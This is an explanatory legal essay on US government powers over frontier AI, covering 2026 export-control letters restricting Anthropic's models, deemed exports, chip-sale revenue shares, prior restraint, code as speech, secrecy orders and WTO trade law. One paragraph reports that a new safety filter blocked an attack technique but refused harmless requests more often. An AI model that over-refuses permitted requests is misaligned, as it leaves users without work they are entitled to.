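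Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule in the EAR that lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

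Both grounds have weaknesses. Under ECRA, several agencies are supposed to identify emerging technologies together, with a chance for the public to comment, before BIS controls them. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. The act mentions individual letters as an interim control, so the dispute is about whether BIS can send one before the agencies have identified the technology.

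The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet the letter also restricted Canadians and Germans. Commerce could answer that anyone with an account might pass access on to a Chinese or Russian agency. That reasoning would be more convincing if Commerce had explained in the letter why narrower measures, such as blocking users in those countries, would not work.

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned to users worldwide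 the next day, while Mythos remained limited to selected organisations.

In return, Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but refused harmless requests more often. The letter reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

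### Is using a model an export?

A person who uses Fable sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but the model stays on those computers. For users in the United States, the government therefore had to rely on the idea of a deemed export, which treats the release of technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. For users abroad, the government had to argue that giving access to the model was the same as sending it.

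The strength of the government's position depends on what the foreign national receives:

| Situation | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to a computer abroad | Yes, if BIS controls the weights |
| A foreign employee in California works directly with the weights | Probably a deemed export |
| A foreign student in Boston sends Fable a prompt | Doubtful |
| A company in Toronto sends Fable a prompt | Doubtful |
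| The model gives a foreign user instructions for building a controlled cyber tool | Possibly, because the answer may itself be controlled technology |

Harvard Law Review gives several reasons to doubt that a prompt and its answer release the model. BIS explained in 2016 that a chance to access technology is not a release, because it does not by itself reveal the technology. The EAR also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work out a program's design from it. Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but distillation, like reverse engineering object code, is laborious reconstruction.

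The same exclusion could weaken even the control on employees. Like object code, weights are not something people read. If a court decided that weights were software in object code form rather than technology, an engineer's access to them might not be a deemed export either.

BIS's past advice also counts against the order. In its opinions on cloud computing, all still on its website, BIS did not treat remote use as an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many members thought BIS had no power over remote access, though legislators sometimes write laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

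The argument about dangerous answers is more promising for the government. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's outputs could qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that the models' answers would help someone build. On this theory, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

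No court settled these questions while the order was in force. Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the order went beyond ECRA. A week later Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, which gave the government a reason to ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. Without a ruling, a company that faces a similar letter will have to argue every point from the beginning.

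BIS's November remote-access rule controls the chips rather than their use, so it avoids the theory behind the June letter. The rule also removed model weights from the control list, Morrison Foerster reported, but BIS can still send another letter.

The threat of restrictions may be enough to give the government much of what it wants. Under President Trump's order of 2 June, companies may choose whether to let the government review new models. But S&P Global reported Kessler's warning in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of companies that stay out. A developer that doubted the legality of a letter restricting its models would still lose its customers while it waited for a judge to rule.

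Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that blocking access to a finished model does not directly slow the development of the next one. A deemed-export rule for weights or training methods could, because a company would have to obtain licences for its foreign researchers or take them off the work. This may be the most powerful part of export law for slowing American developers, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to keep the American lead. Rozenshtein warns that it could also exclude the people best able to fix a safety problem.

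### Charging for permission to export

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The rule dates from 1787, when southern states feared that the new Congress would tax their crops. It raises the question of whether the government's share of Nvidia's chip sales to China, first set at 15 percent for the H20 and then at 25 percent for the H200, is an unconstitutional export tax.

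The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters for a service but not to tax their exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a harbour maintenance charge of 0.125 percent of cargo value, as applied to exports, because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour. A share of chip revenue has even less to do with the cost of a service. A 25 percent share of a $1 billion sale is $250 million, far more than BIS spends on reviewing an application.

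ECRA separately provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering an application for an export licence (GovInfo). The 15 percent arrangement seems to conflict directly with this ban, since Nvidia agreed to pay while it was seeking licences.

Nvidia's agreement may not be enough to make that arrangement legal. The simplest defence is that a voluntary payment is not a tax, and that the government did not have to allow the sales at all. But courts often forbid the government to demand that someone give up a constitutional protection in exchange for a benefit, even one it could refuse. The White House said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the plan's legality. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

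For the H200, the government instead imposed a 25 percent tariff, charged when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. It can defend this as a tax on imports, which the Constitution permits, and as a security tariff under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The tariff is also harder to call a licence fee, because customs officers collect it whether or not the licence is granted.

A challenger would reply that the tariff is in effect an export tax. It exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so much of the burden falls on chips that are imported and then re-exported. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Supreme Court treated a tax on shipping documents as a tax on the exports themselves. That precedent helps the challenger, but the Taiwanese chips do enter the country, and courts give presidents wide freedom over security tariffs. The case against the 15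 percent payment is stronger than the case against the tariff.

Courts may never rule on either challenge. A person who sues must normally show a direct injury, and the companies that pay have the clearest one. But these companies would rather sell the chips at a lower profit than win a case and lose their licences.

### Prior restraint

The Constitution limits export rules more strictly when they stop people from communicating ideas. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs, is unconstitutional. The government can punish some speech afterwards much more easily than it can prevent it.

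The leading case concerned the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. *The New York Times* began publishing extracts in June 1971, and the government obtained a temporary court order to stop it. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the newspapers could continue. In a very short main opinion, the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Later lawyers use the test from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, under which the government can block publication only if disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. Some justices also stressed that Congress had passed no law allowing the government to block publication.

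Eight years later the government had such a law in the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Robert Warren relied on it when he blocked the article about the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*. He also thought technical details were more dangerous than a history of past decisions. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that a country would need a great deal of equipment and skill to build the bomb. But he feared that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information.

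The case offers the government some help with AI, because the judge accepted a less certain danger given how great the possible harm was. It is a weak precedent, however, since it is a preliminary ruling by a trial judge that no higher court reviewed.

### Code as speech

AI research often takes the form of computer code, so it matters whether code counts as speech. The main cases come from the dispute over encryption in the 1990s.

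Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it with its source code, the version programmers write and read. The government told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal promptly in court.

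The Bernstein panel limited its ruling to source code and gave no opinion on object code. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger group never decided the appeal. Lawyers often quote the opinion, but it is not binding on any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The government let him export the printed chapter of his textbook that contained a program, but required a licence for the same program in electronic form. In a ruling that still stands, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

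The *Junger* court gave code less protection than the *Bernstein* panel had. It reasoned that because code also makes a computer do something, the government can regulate that function if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back for a judge to apply this test to the new encryption rules, so it did not decide whether the old licence requirement was lawful.

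The two opinions suggest that a paper on a training method would have strong protection and the code for it somewhat less. Model weights are further from ordinary speech, since they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think a licensing scheme for releasing models could survive even if courts did protect the weights, provided it had proper procedures. The flaws the Bernstein panel found show that the scheme would need clear standards, a short deadline for the agency and quick review by a judge. The June letter to Anthropic had none of these.

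### Why secrecy orders remain untested

A secrecy order looks like a prior restraint, because it bars inventors in advance from disclosing their own ideas. Yet no court appears to have ruled on whether the Invention Secrecy Act violates the First Amendment. The closest official opinion dates from 1978, when Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional as applied to privately developed cryptography. Their opinion concerned a different law, but much of its reasoning would apply to a secrecy order on a private invention.

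Few people are well placed to challenge a secrecy order on constitutional grounds. Most orders cover the work of military laboratories and contractors, who usually agreed to secrecy in advance. The Supreme Court upheld such agreements in 1980, when it made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's approval. A private inventor who receives a "John Doe" order has signed no such agreement and so has the best constitutional claim. The government has issued few of these orders in recent years, and it can end a promising lawsuit by settling it.

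Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two private inventors, sued the Air Force over secrecy orders on their patent applications. The government paid $63,000 to settle, a small sum given that a ruling might have endangered the whole system of secrecy orders. The court never decided whether the orders violated the inventors' right to free speech.

The government would have reasonable arguments if a case went to judgment. An inventor chooses to apply for a patent, a valuable government benefit, and can claim compensation for an order. Congress also explicitly authorised the orders, as it had the injunction in the *Progressive* case. But an order also forbids the inventor to discuss the idea with anyone, even if the inventor withdraws the application. The standard for an order, "detrimental to the national security", is also far looser than a test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Under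 that stricter test, an order on an ordinary improvement in training efficiency would be hard to defend, whereas one on a working method for disabling a power grid might pass.

### A law to classify AI research

The government could not set up research classification for AI under its present powers. The executive order on classified information covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it excludes discoveries that a private laboratory makes with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to published research.

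A president might try to read one of these laws more broadly, but the Supreme Court has made that harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this "major questions" doctrine to AI regulation, so they think Congress would have to pass a new law.

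A law would give the government the authority to classify research, but classification would still raise a free speech problem. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, which courts would uphold only if the government could show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. University research has the strongest protection, and courts might protect companies' for-profit research somewhat less.

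A typical AI finding would probably fail this test. If a researcher published a way to halve the cost of training, someone else would still have to obtain chips, train a model and misuse it before anyone came to harm. The government could argue, as it did about the hydrogen bomb, that judges should not wait for certainty when the possible catastrophe is so large. That argument gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, but it fits a few especially dangerous methods much better than AI research as a whole.

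Contracts would be legally safer. The government could offer laboratories money, computing power or classified information if their staff agreed to security rules, and courts would probably enforce those agreements as they did Snepp's. The resulting security would resemble what Aschenbrenner proposed for the leading laboratories. The rules would not bind a university or start-up that declined the offer.

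### Trade law

International law treats export taxes and export restrictions in almost the opposite way to the US Constitution. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, lets countries tax their exports but generally forbids them to restrict exports through bans, quotas or licences. The chip controls must therefore qualify for one of the agreement's exceptions.

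The United States relies on the national security exception. It allows a country to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. Two of these circumstances could apply to chips: trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and a war or "other emergency in international relations".

The United States holds that each government judges for itself whether the security exception applies. WTO panels, the groups of experts who hear disputes, have disagreed with this view since 2019. In a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods, a panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. On 9 December 2022, another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it did not consider the situation grave enough.

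Three days later, China filed its complaint about the October 2022 chip controls. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security. The complaint appears never to have moved beyond the first stage, in which the two governments are supposed to consult each other.

The United States would have a better defence for its chip controls than it had for its steel tariffs. China's armed forces use AI, and advanced chips sold to a civilian company can end up in military work. A panel might still ask why the controls also cover companies with no military customers, and whether a long rivalry counts as an emergency. Charging for licences would make the defence harder, because selling exceptions for 25 percent of the chips' price raises doubt about how essential the security interest is.

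Even a Chinese victory at the WTO would change little. Its appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A country that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, as the United States did after it lost the steel case.

China also benefits from the weakness of trade law. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a WTO case against Chinese quotas on rare earths, and China removed the quotas the following year. China now defends its mineral licences on security grounds, and the United States can hardly ask a panel to reject that defence while insisting that panels cannot review its own security claims.
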